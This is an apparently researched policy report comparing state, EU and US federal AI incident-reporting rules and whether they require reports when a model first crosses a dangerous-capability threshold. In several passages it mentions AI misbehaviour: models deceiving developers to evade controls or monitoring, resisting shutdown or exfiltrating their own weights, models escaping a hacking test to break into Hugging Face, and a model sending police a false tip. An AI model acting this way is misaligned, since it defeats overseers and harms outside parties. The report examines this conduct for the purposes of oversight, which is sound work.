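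The amendments would have required developers to publish their thresholds, how they would assess whether a model had reached one, and what they would do if it had. When releasing a model, developers would have had to disclose whether it had reached a threshold. The amendments would also have made it a "critical safety incident" to reach "for the first time" a dangerous-capability or catastrophic-risk threshold defined in the developer's own safety protocol. Developers would have had to report this within 15 days of discovering it.

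The clause was not limited to released models, so it would have covered a crossing that a company found during development. But it did not make clear whether "first" meant the developer's first model to reach a threshold or the first time each model did so. "Attaining" a threshold also suggests that the model has definitely reached it, so a developer that could not rule out a crossing might have argued that it had nothing to report. On that reading, the clause would have missed precautionary designations such as those of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

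The penalties for late reports would also have been mild. A company that broke the law unknowingly and created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe could have been fined at most $10,000. For a first violation of this kind, it could have avoided the fine by filing the missing report within 30 days of a notice from the Attorney General. A company that knowingly withheld a report could have been fined up to $100,000, or more if withholding it created such a risk.

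By September, Wiener had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The same committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists the main changes, which include cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing independent audits. Two others bear directly on crossings. The bill now folded its separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk", and it required actual harm for certain kinds of critical safety incident. The bill's definition of an incident also no longer included the first-crossing clause, though the list does not mention this change.

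The committee gave no reason for removing the clause. Merging the definitions took away one of the terms the clause relied on, but Wiener could have reworded it, because large developers still had to define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The move towards actual harm is a likelier explanation, since a crossing harms nobody by itself.

The Assembly passed the narrower bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, according to a Senate floor analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). The Senate accepted the changes the next day, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

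### What California's law requires

The table compares the July amendments with the final definition and with SB 3261, a separate Illinois bill that borrows much of California's wording.

| Kind of event | California, July 2025 amendments | California, final definition | Illinois SB 3261 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without permission | An incident | An incident only if it results in death or bodily injury | An incident, as is releasing the weights by accident |
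| A catastrophic risk materialises | An incident if harm results | An incident if harm results | An incident if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model | An incident if it causes death, injury or property damage | An incident if it causes death or bodily injury | An incident if it causes death or injury, or shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
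| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | An incident, except in a test designed to elicit this | The same, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | As in California's final definition |
| A model reaches a threshold for the first time | An incident | Not listed | Not listed |

California defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A threshold crossing can be good evidence that this risk exists, but the second kind of incident in the table occurs only when the risk has resulted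 in harm.

Besides crossings, the final definition leaves out some thefts of model weights. If criminals stole the weights of a model that could help make novel biological weapons, the July text would have counted the theft alone as a critical safety incident. The first entry in the final definition counts it only once someone has died or been hurt, and by then the thieves could have made any number of copies.

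Still, California treats at least one warning sign as an incident. A model that deceives its developer can trigger a report even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law may cover deception but not a crossing because deception is something a model does rather than something it could do, which roughly matches Wei and Heim's distinction between events and conditions. That reason is less convincing if the report is meant to warn officials, since an ability to make weapons could matter more to them than one deceptive act.

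Under the enacted reporting rules, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report if it learns more.

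The state and the public learn about capabilities in other ways. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing.

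The July version would have made companies publish their internal-use assessments. The final law keeps the summaries confidential, which protects sensitive details but prevents outside experts from checking them.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois and New York followed California's general approach but gave developers less time. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the House 110–0 and the Senate by a large majority in May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The act requires safety frameworks, reports at release, periodic summaries of risks from internal use and reports of critical safety incidents. The state's emergency management agency will run the reporting system in consultation with the Attorney General.

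SB 315 also requires annual independent audits, which California considered and dropped. An auditor might find that a model had crossed a threshold and that the company had not applied the safeguards it promised. Audits are useful for checking whether companies follow their frameworks, but they provide poor early warning because an audit could come many months after the crossing.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text legislators passed in June 2025 covered certain events, such as the theft of a model's weights or a critical failure of its controls, if they gave evidence of an increased risk of severe harm. A test result might give such evidence, but it was not a listed event. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law but did not add crossings.

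Both states set a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident. The Assembly committee in California noticed New York's shorter deadline in July 2025 and asked whether prompt reporting was necessary for an effective response. California responded with a separate 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The length of the deadline makes no difference for crossings, because neither the 72-hour period nor California's 15-day period begins when a developer finds a dangerous capability.

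SB 3261, the Illinois bill in the table above, is the clearest example of a law's definitions not matching its purpose. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, states in its findings that reporting critical safety incidents lets the government "respond effectively if the advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models. This is close to the argument for reporting crossings. But a company could discover such a capability in a test and have no incident to report, because none of the bill's four kinds of incident covers the discovery.

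The finding can also be read more narrowly, to mean that the government learns about new capabilities from the accidents that reveal them. A developer that loses control of a model may have to report the incident under SB 3261 because it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and officials would learn from the report what the model can do. But learning this way wastes the main advantage of testing, which is that developers can find a capability before it causes an accident. The July version of SB 53 had the opposite mismatch, because its definition of an incident included emerging capabilities, which its findings did not mention.

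Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect a developer from liability for catastrophic harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol, followed it and published a report when it released the model. The protocol must explain how the developer will assess whether a model has reached a threshold, and summarise what it might do if so. The bill would not require developers to report incidents.

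A first crossing could still matter under SB 3444. A developer can skip the new protocol and report if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model's capabilities or risks and those of a model it has already evaluated in a similar way. That would be hard to argue if the new model had reached a threshold that the old one had not, so the developer could lose its legal protection unless it published a new protocol and report. However, it could wait until release to publish them, and the government would get no separate notice. Of these state texts, only the July 2025 version of SB 53 lists a first crossing as an incident.

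### The EU's separate channels for harm and capability

The EU's AI Act also defines incidents by their results. A "serious incident" is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report these incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

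The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns "undue delay" into fixed periods for the companies that sign it, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
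- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Companies that sign the Code report capability findings separately from incidents. They define tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They give the AI Office their safety framework and, when they put a model on the EU market, a Model Report with their evaluation results and their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. An official who reads both documents can learn that a model has reached a new tier, and might have known roughly when to expect it.

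In Wei and Heim's terms, sending a Model Report to the AI Office is reporting, because it has a single recipient, but it is not incident reporting, because a product launch triggers it. If a company finds a dangerous capability in March and launches the model in June, the Model Report is due in June, whereas an incident report would be due within days of the discovery. The Model Report is better for judging whether a release is safe, because it describes the capability alongside the safeguards. It is much less useful to officials who need to warn hospitals or software companies while the model is still in development.

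The Code comes closer to Ortega's proposal once a model is on the market. A company must update the Model Report if it has reason to believe its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds, and finding a dangerous capability after release could give it that reason. A company whose justification already assumed the capability might have nothing to update, just as under Ortega's rule. But the Code treats the update as a revision to a safety document, without the fixed deadlines that apply to a death or a cyberattack.

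The EU does require prompt notice when a model reaches one kind of threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the AI Act's computing threshold, or of learning that it will. This applies even if the model has harmed nobody and is not on sale. The EU has therefore accepted early notice in principle, but only for computing power, which is a rough guide to danger.

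### Two events of 2026

Two events involving OpenAI in the summer of 2026 offer a practical test of these definitions. The July break-in at Hugging Face was an actual attack, while Astra's Critical designation was a test finding that harmed nobody.

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time, and the break-in does not fit its definition neatly. The entries on stolen weights and loss of control require death or injury, and none was reported. The models carried out a cyberattack, but nothing suggests harm near the scale of a catastrophic risk. The remaining entry, on deception, may seem to apply because the models got around their developer's controls, and a test of hacking ability is not necessarily "designed to elicit" an escape from the test itself. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously a "deceptive technique" against the developer. OpenAI could reasonably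 have argued that it owed California no report.

The July 2025 text would have been more likely to cover the break-in, because it included a loss of control that damaged property and defined property to include intangibles such as data. Illinois's SB 3261 would probably have covered it even without damage, since models that escape a test and attack another company are good evidence of a higher catastrophic risk. In the EU, the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is the closest fit.

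Astra is simpler. No law in the table below made the finding about it an incident.

| Rule | Break-in at Hugging Face | Astra's Critical designation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 amendments | Probably an incident if it damaged property or data | An incident once Astra had "attained" the threshold |
| SB 53, final definition | Doubtful; depends mainly on what counts as deception | Not an incident |
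| Illinois SB 3261 | Probably an incident | Not an incident |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably an incident, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Not an incident, but the findings belong in the Model Report |

The dropped clause would have required a report before Astra's release only if its 15-day reporting period had started early enough. OpenAI confirmed the crossing sometime between 18 August and 1 September, so a period starting at confirmation would have ended between 2 and 16 September. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, so the report could have been due almost two weeks after the release. If the period had started on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a crossing, the report would have been due on 22 August, 12 days before the release.

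OpenAI told the public on 7 August, well before either deadline, even though no such clause required it to. The clause would have mattered more for a developer that preferred to say nothing until launch. Under the final law, that developer could have kept quiet about a model like Astra for most of August.

California left out crossings as part of a broader choice to limit incidents mostly to death and injury. That choice excluded a test result that hurt nobody, but it also left unclear whether the law covers an actual attack by AI models on another company. A legislature could reasonably reject the first-crossing clause and still want to know about such an attack.

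### The case for leaving crossings out

The main attraction of defining incidents by harm is that the trigger is clear. It is usually easy to establish that a death or a theft has occurred, but deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement, as it did with Astra. A company that faces a penalty for reporting late should be able to tell when the deadline starts.

Opponents of SB 53 made a similar complaint before Wiener accepted the first-crossing clause. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group quoted in the committee's July analysis, objected that companies might face liability for "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups wanted legislators to remove vague triggers and give developers more time to investigate, because they may not know all the facts within 15 days.

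These concerns are reasonable, but the final law does not avoid them. A developer still has to decide whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is at least as hard as comparing test results with its own threshold. The law also lets companies amend their reports, so a developer could file a short notice of a crossing and correct it after more tests. The trade groups wanted the bill to focus more on models' capabilities and less on developers' size. They were arguing about which companies the law should cover, but it is hard to hold that capabilities are the best guide to risk and also that reports of them would not be useful to officials.

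A narrow definition also keeps the number of reports down, which matters in California because the Office of Emergency Services must review every critical safety incident report that developers submit. If developers had to report every new model that reached a threshold earlier models had already reached, staff might spend less time on actual emergencies. Requiring reports only for first crossings, which are rare, would largely solve this problem.

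A better argument is that the state offices receiving the reports may not be able to act on them. An emergency services office can respond to a release of toxic gas, but it may not have anyone who can interpret a virology evaluation. The committee had already wondered whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. If a state cannot act on a capability report, collecting it creates a security risk for little benefit. California's law allows the office to pass incident reports to the federal government, which has more relevant expertise, but it would make more sense for a developer to notify a technical agency directly.

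Finally, legislators could argue that frameworks already deal with crossings. Large developers in California must define their thresholds, apply safeguards and publish their assessment results when they release a model. If a model is released soon after testing, a separate incident report might arrive only days before the public documents and repeat much of their content. This argument is weakest for a model that the company keeps internal for months or never releases.

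### Models used only inside the company

The committee acknowledged in its September analysis that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model is released to the public, and for this reason it required summaries of risks from internal use.

The summaries partly fill this reporting gap, but officials may have to wait months for them. Suppose a developer sends California a summary on 1 March and finds on 2 March that an internal model has crossed its most serious biological threshold. On the default schedule, the next summary is due around 1 June. Under the dropped clause, the report would have been due on 17 March. The developer could also propose a slower schedule, if it was reasonable.

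The law also does not clearly require the summary to mention the crossing. The developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and it might conclude that the risk is low because only trusted staff can use the model. It could report that conclusion without giving much prominence to the capability. Officials preparing for similar models elsewhere would need to know about the capability even if the company had its own model well under control.

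The gap is wider for smaller companies. In California, only developers with revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework or send summaries of internal risks. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to tell anyone if it found a dangerous capability in an unreleased model. Few companies with less revenue than that can afford to train a frontier model, although a well-funded start-up might be able to.

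In the EU, the Model Report is due when a company puts a model on the market, so a model that the company keeps for itself may never have one. The AI Office might still know from the company's framework that the company expected to reach a higher tier, and from the computing notice that a large model existed. But it would not learn from either document that the model had reached that tier.

The government could also learn of a crossing from employees. California protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Such a report could expose a company that concealed a dangerous model. But employees would be less protected when reporting a crossing that the company appeared to be managing well, because the danger might not yet be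 specific or substantial. It would also be unfair to make early warning depend on employees' willingness to risk their careers.

California's law lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then satisfy California's reporting rules by complying with the federal ones. If Congress made dangerous capabilities reportable, as the AI Incident Reporting Act would, California could benefit without restoring the clause it dropped.

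## The AI Incident Reporting Act

A bill in Congress would make dangerous capabilities themselves reportable, as California considered doing in 2025. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. It would give developers of the most capable models seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

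In a press release reproduced in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Moran argues that the government needs information to act quickly when "something goes wrong". That reason fits the theft of a model better than a test result showing a dangerous capability, since a model can have such a capability without anything having gone wrong. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network and a supporter of the bill, addressed capabilities directly, saying the government needs "a reliable window into powerful AI models developing dangerous capabilities".

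### What developers would report

The reporting duty applies to "covered" models, which the Secretary of Commerce designates. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill lists seven kinds of "reportable activity".

| Paragraph | What the developer must report |
|---|---|
| A | Behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to escape human control, for example by deceiving its testers or resisting shutdown |
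| B | Theft of a model's weights, an attempt with a credible prospect of success, or signs that a model is trying to send the weights out by itself |
| C | Capabilities that could materially help offensive cyber operations against important software or infrastructure |
| D | Evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown it can materially speed up or automate AI research |
| E | Capabilities that could materially help people to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons |
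| F | A near miss that ended harmlessly only because of luck or someone outside the company |
| G | Anything else the Secretary adds by regulation |

Paragraphs C, D and E each have a condition about seriousness. C and E cover only help at a scale, speed or level of sophistication that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. D applies only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the speed-up could have serious implications for either. These conditions serve roughly the same purpose as the word "significantly" in the nuclear rule on unanalyzed conditions, although "could" makes them easier to meet.

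Test results count under the capability paragraphs, C, D and E. Paragraph A excludes some behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it. Because the drafters left that exclusion out of the other paragraphs, a developer could not easily argue that a laboratory finding of a dangerous capability is exempt.

Good safeguards do not remove the duty either. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon still has that capability if the developer's classifiers block every such request. By contrast, the developer reports a near miss under F only if something other than its own safeguards prevented the harm, such as a supplier refusing an order for materials. Officials would therefore learn about dangerous capabilities that a developer has under control, but not about every attack that its safeguards stopped.

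### When the seven days begin

The reporting deadline runs from the date the developer "knows, or reasonably believes," that reportable activity has occurred, so a developer could not wait for certainty. The Secretary must write rules that allow developers to report before they have all the facts. A developer would then send supplementary reports as it learned more.

But it is unclear whether a precautionary designation amounts to a reasonable belief, because a company may be unable to rule out an ability it thinks its model probably lacks. The word "could" in C and E refers to what people might do with a capability, not to whether the model has one, so it does not solve this. Adding "or cannot rule out" to the clause would cover designations such as Claude Opus 4's.

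The reporting period starts only when a company believes an incident has occurred, so the bill also doesn't penalize slow detection. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A seven-day reporting period would have begun only in late September, so the bill would have done nothing about most of the delay. It would also do nothing about the delay if a company tested a model for dangerous capabilities months later than it could have. Each report must include the date or approximate period of discovery, but need not include the date the capability appeared.

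The Secretary must require faster reports when a risk of serious harm is imminent or ongoing, but the bill leaves the deadline to regulation. The Secretary would then have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. Moran's press release lists evidence that a model can improve itself among the incidents that trigger this notice, but under the bill such evidence would trigger it only if the risk were imminent or ongoing.

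Congress might hear about less urgent findings late or not at all, because the bill's 30-day deadline for informing Congress contains a cross-reference to supplementary reports. Read literally, the deadline would not cover a developer's initial report of a weapons capability unless the developer later added to it. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the initial report is usually the one Congress would most want to know about.

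### Confidentiality and penalties

A useful report is also risky for the company that writes it. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and when staff knew, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps people trying to prevent the next incident. The bill addresses this in several ways:

- Reports are exempt from federal, state and local laws on public access to records.
- Sending a report does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege.
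- Nobody may use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. The same goes for material that the developer created solely to prepare it.
- No federal, state or local government may use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

Agencies can still use a report to respond to a danger or to check whether the developer complied with the reporting law. The developer also remains liable for the underlying conduct if someone can prove it from other information. For example, a lawyer could demand the original test results, because the developer ran those tests for its own reasons and not solely to write a report.

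The ban on using reports to regulate is harder to apply. Suppose a report shows that a developer skipped a safeguard it promised in its safety framework. California could not use the report to enforce its own law, though it could use the system card if the card showed the same thing. Commerce could share the report with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but they would have to follow the same limits. If Commerce wanted to impose stricter rules on the developer because of the report, it would have to argue that it was preventing a danger rather than regulating.

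This bargain is reasonable for capability reports, because the developer may have done nothing wrong and officials mainly need the information. It is more generous for thefts and escapes, which a company's carelessness may have caused.

Commerce could demand records, issue subpoenas and impose a penalty of up to $2 million per violation. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a report that was 30 days late could lead to penalties of up to $60 million. In setting the amount, the Secretary would have to consider factors such as the gravity of the violation and any good-faith effort to comply.

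### Whether to report a capability once or repeatedly

The dropped Californian clause applied when a model reached a threshold "for the first time". Moran's bill never uses the word "first" and refers instead to activity that "has occurred", which suits an event such as a theft but not a lasting ability. A developer could read the reporting duty in at least three ways.

**Each developer would report once for each capability.** OpenAI, for example, would report its first model that could materially help cyberattacks, and nothing further under C. This would keep the number of reports low, but it fits the text poorly because the duty concerns activity "related to a covered model". OpenAI would also not have to tell officials about a much more dangerous successor.

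The developer would file one report for each covered model within seven days of learning that the model had a listed capability. Supplementary reports would cover any later discoveries about the same model.

Because C and E define the activity as the capability itself, one could argue that the activity occurs for as long as the model has that capability. A developer might then have to file a new report every week, even with nothing new to report.

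The most natural reading of the bill is that a developer must make one report for each model. A developer learns on a particular date that a particular model has an ability, and the provision for supplementary reports would be largely redundant if the main duty recurred. The bill also requires the Secretary to minimise duplication and "undue reporting burden", which counts against weekly reports. The drawback of counting by model is that developers would file a series of similar notices.

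If a company assumed that its report on one model covered the next, and Commerce disagreed 100 days after the second report was due, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Commerce could prevent this misunderstanding by issuing guidelines that required a report for each model and a supplement whenever the dangerous capability increased materially. It could also allow a short form for a successor no more capable than the last model.

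The guidelines would also need to define what counts as a new model. The bill extends the reporting duty to anyone who substantially modifies a covered model, for example by training it further, if the Secretary determines that the change makes the model meet a threshold. A company that adapted another developer's openly released model might therefore have to file its own report.

### When a capability makes a model both covered and reportable

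The rules for designating models create another difficulty. When setting the thresholds for coverage, the Secretary must give "particular weight" to whether a model is capable of engaging in reportable activity or presents a significant risk of it. The same capabilities can therefore bring a model under the law and require a report as soon as it is covered.

Suppose a developer learns in March that its model is good at building cyberattacks, and Commerce designates the model in October, partly for that reason. The developer would already have something to report. Under a literal reading, the seven-day reporting period would have started in March and ended before the duty to report existed. Commerce would presumably start the seven days at designation instead. The first reports would then list abilities that developers had known about for months, giving officials a useful baseline but little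 early warning.

How Commerce designates models matters even more. The bill requires it to set thresholds for which models are covered and to "designate" those models, but does not specify whether it must name each one. If Commerce could designate a whole class in advance, a developer that found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model would know that the model was covered and that it had to report within seven days. If Commerce had to name each model, it could not designate one it had never heard of, so the developer of a secret model would not have to report, even though officials most need a report in that case.

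The bill allows "capability or other thresholds", so Commerce could avoid much of the problem by covering any model whose training passed a set amount of computation. The developer would then report when later tests revealed a listed ability. Commerce might also keep a capability threshold for smaller models.

### Applying the bill to three findings

The table shows how the bill would apply to three cases if it and its regulations had taken effect on 1 January 2026. The cases are OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical, Anthropic's figure for how much of its AI research Claude leads, and a hypothetical finding on 1 July that a new Anthropic model had reached CB-1, the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The first two columns of dates apply if a model is covered as soon as it meets a published threshold. The last applies if Commerce names all three models on 1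 October.

| Finding | One report per developer | One report per model | Commerce names the model on 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (C) | No new report if the February finding on GPT-5.3-Codex counted; that report was due by 12 February | Due 13 August if doubt is enough; between 25 August and 8 September if OpenAI had to confirm | Due 8 October |
| Claude's share of research (D) | Clock starts on an unknown date, probably between February and August | Depends on which model did the work | Due 8 October, if D applies |
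| Imaginary CB-1 finding (E) | No new report; the report on earlier models was due 8 January | Due 8 July | Due 8 October |

Astra fits paragraph C closely because the paragraph mentions "chaining" vulnerabilities, which Astra did in testing. In the table, the seven days run from either OpenAI's first doubts on 6 August or its confirmation between 18 August and 1 September. As with California's dropped clause, waiting for confirmation could have put the deadline after the model's release.

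But paragraph C does not require a model to reach Critical. OpenAI had already rated the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol at High, and a model at that level could well help with serious cyberattacks. So OpenAI probably had reason to believe before 6 August that Astra met paragraph C, and under that reading the latest plausible deadline is 13 August. In this respect the bill is better than a rule tied to a company's top threshold, because officials would find out sooner.

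Paragraph D is much harder to apply. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An increase that large in six months is surely the kind of development the drafters had in mind.

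Yet the words "when unprompted" may exclude Claude's work from the paragraph. The bill does not define "unprompted". If it means that nobody asked the model to do research, Claude's work is probably excluded, since people presumably assigned most of it. Work that Claude led could count if the term means only that nobody guided the model at each step. The first meaning would exclude most of the automation that companies are deliberately building, which seems strange for a paragraph about automated AI research.

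It is also unclear when the figure became material. Suppose that Commerce considered 10% of a company's research to be material, and that Claude's share was 1% in February. The share first exceeded 10% in May if it rose by the same number of percentage points each month, or in July if it grew by the same factor each month. A company that measured its share only in August could truthfully say that it did not know when the share passed 10%. The figure also covers the whole company, while the bill requires evidence about a particular model.

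Anthropic would have found it harder to deny that the change could have serious implications, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes.

A CB-1 finding matches paragraph E well, because both concern help for people who could not otherwise make such weapons. But Anthropic would probably have to file another notice for most of its new top models, because it has applied the corresponding safeguards since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If Anthropic could say only that it was unable to rule out CB-1, it might also argue that it had no reasonable belief to report.

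### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill on 23 July 2026. Obernolte said it focuses on the largest developers and requires "timely reporting of serious safety incidents", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also replace differing state rules with one national standard.

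The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the second requires harm, so the bill is broader than California's law. However, none of the four covers a dangerous capability on its own. A developer would have 72 hours to report a model that escaped its controls, but a test showing that the model could help make a biological weapon would not count as an incident.

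Officials could still learn of the capability in other ways. As in California, large developers would send regular summaries of the risks from their internal models, and developers would publish assessments when they released a model. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside evaluator.

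That evaluator's duty comes closest to requiring a report of a first crossing. The evaluator must report to Commerce within seven days if it determines, because of "emergent model capabilities" or other new information, that an earlier finding of acceptable risk is no longer valid. It must do the same if something the developer told the government in response to an assessment is no longer accurate. This closely resembles Ortega's rule about weakened safety claims, except that an outsider makes the judgement. Like Ortega's rule, it doesn't cover capabilities that were already allowed for.

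The evaluator would also usually report later than the developer could. Suppose a company finds a dangerous ability on 1 August. The evaluator asks for the results on 20 August and decides on 1 September that its earlier assessment no longer holds. The evaluator's report would be due on 8 September, whereas the company's own report would have been due on 8 August under Moran's bill.

The FRONTIER Act is stronger than Moran's bill once officials know about a serious danger. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Moran's bill gives the Secretary no comparable power over a model. But the FRONTIER Act's section on incident reports only limits who can see them. It does not bar officials from using the reports against the company, so developers might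 write them more cautiously.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, with members of Congress. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to Commerce, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically assess developers and their models, and would have to tell Commerce of any "imminent enumerated risk" they found within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

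The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A dangerous capability would therefore not trigger the evaluator's duty by itself. If OpenAI's safeguards for Astra worked as intended, an evaluator could agree that the model was at Critical and still find no imminent risk. The 72-hour deadline also may not produce a faster report than Moran's seven days, because it runs from the end of the assessment, which could be weeks after the developer found the capability.

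Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could order a suspension. In June, Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks because of a restriction that a government agency imposed without this kind of process. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models".

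Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* objects that a company the law would regulate helped write it, and that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are high. Those thresholds are defensible for shutting down a model but too high for deciding when to inform officials, because a report burdens the developer far less than a shutdown.

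| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a capability reportable by itself? | Yes | No | No |
| Who reports a newly found danger? | The developer | The evaluator, if an earlier finding no longer holds | The evaluator, if the risk is imminent |
| When does the clock start? | The developer knows or reasonably believes | The evaluator decides | The evaluator completes its assessment |
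| Time allowed | Seven days | Seven days, or 72 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours |

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the three was law at the start of December. Moran had hoped that a short bill would move faster than a broad one. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) reported that he presented his bill as an early-warning mechanism with a better chance of bipartisan support. It had still not passed five months later. If Congress enacted it, Commerce would then have 180 days to write the regulations and designate models.

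Moran also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which takes a nearly opposite approach to test findings. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, but only if it occurred outside structured testing and involved a system offered to third parties. A capability a developer found in an unreleased model would meet neither condition.

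The FRONTIER Act was changing the most. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models and hoped for a committee vote in September. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The disclosures could partly overlap with Moran's paragraph D. Trahan had published a summary of the new version on 19 November, but not the text.

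The main dispute over that rewrite was about state law. The original would have stopped states from adding their own incident-reporting duties, while Trahan's version would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the industry's preference for a single national standard. Under the original, the federal definition of an incident would have left out threshold crossings, and a state probably could not have revived California's first-crossing clause to cover them. Trahan's version would set a federal minimum, so states could still require reports of crossings.

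Anthropic's proposal was still an early, private draft in November and one of several competing texts, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would override some state laws on incident reporting, so it faces the same dispute.

All the introduced bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which leaves Moran in the minority, though he co-chairs a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts pressure for rules on frontier models but describes their scope and timing as uncertain, because a Republican president would still have to sign them.

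## How a reporting duty changes what developers test and disclose

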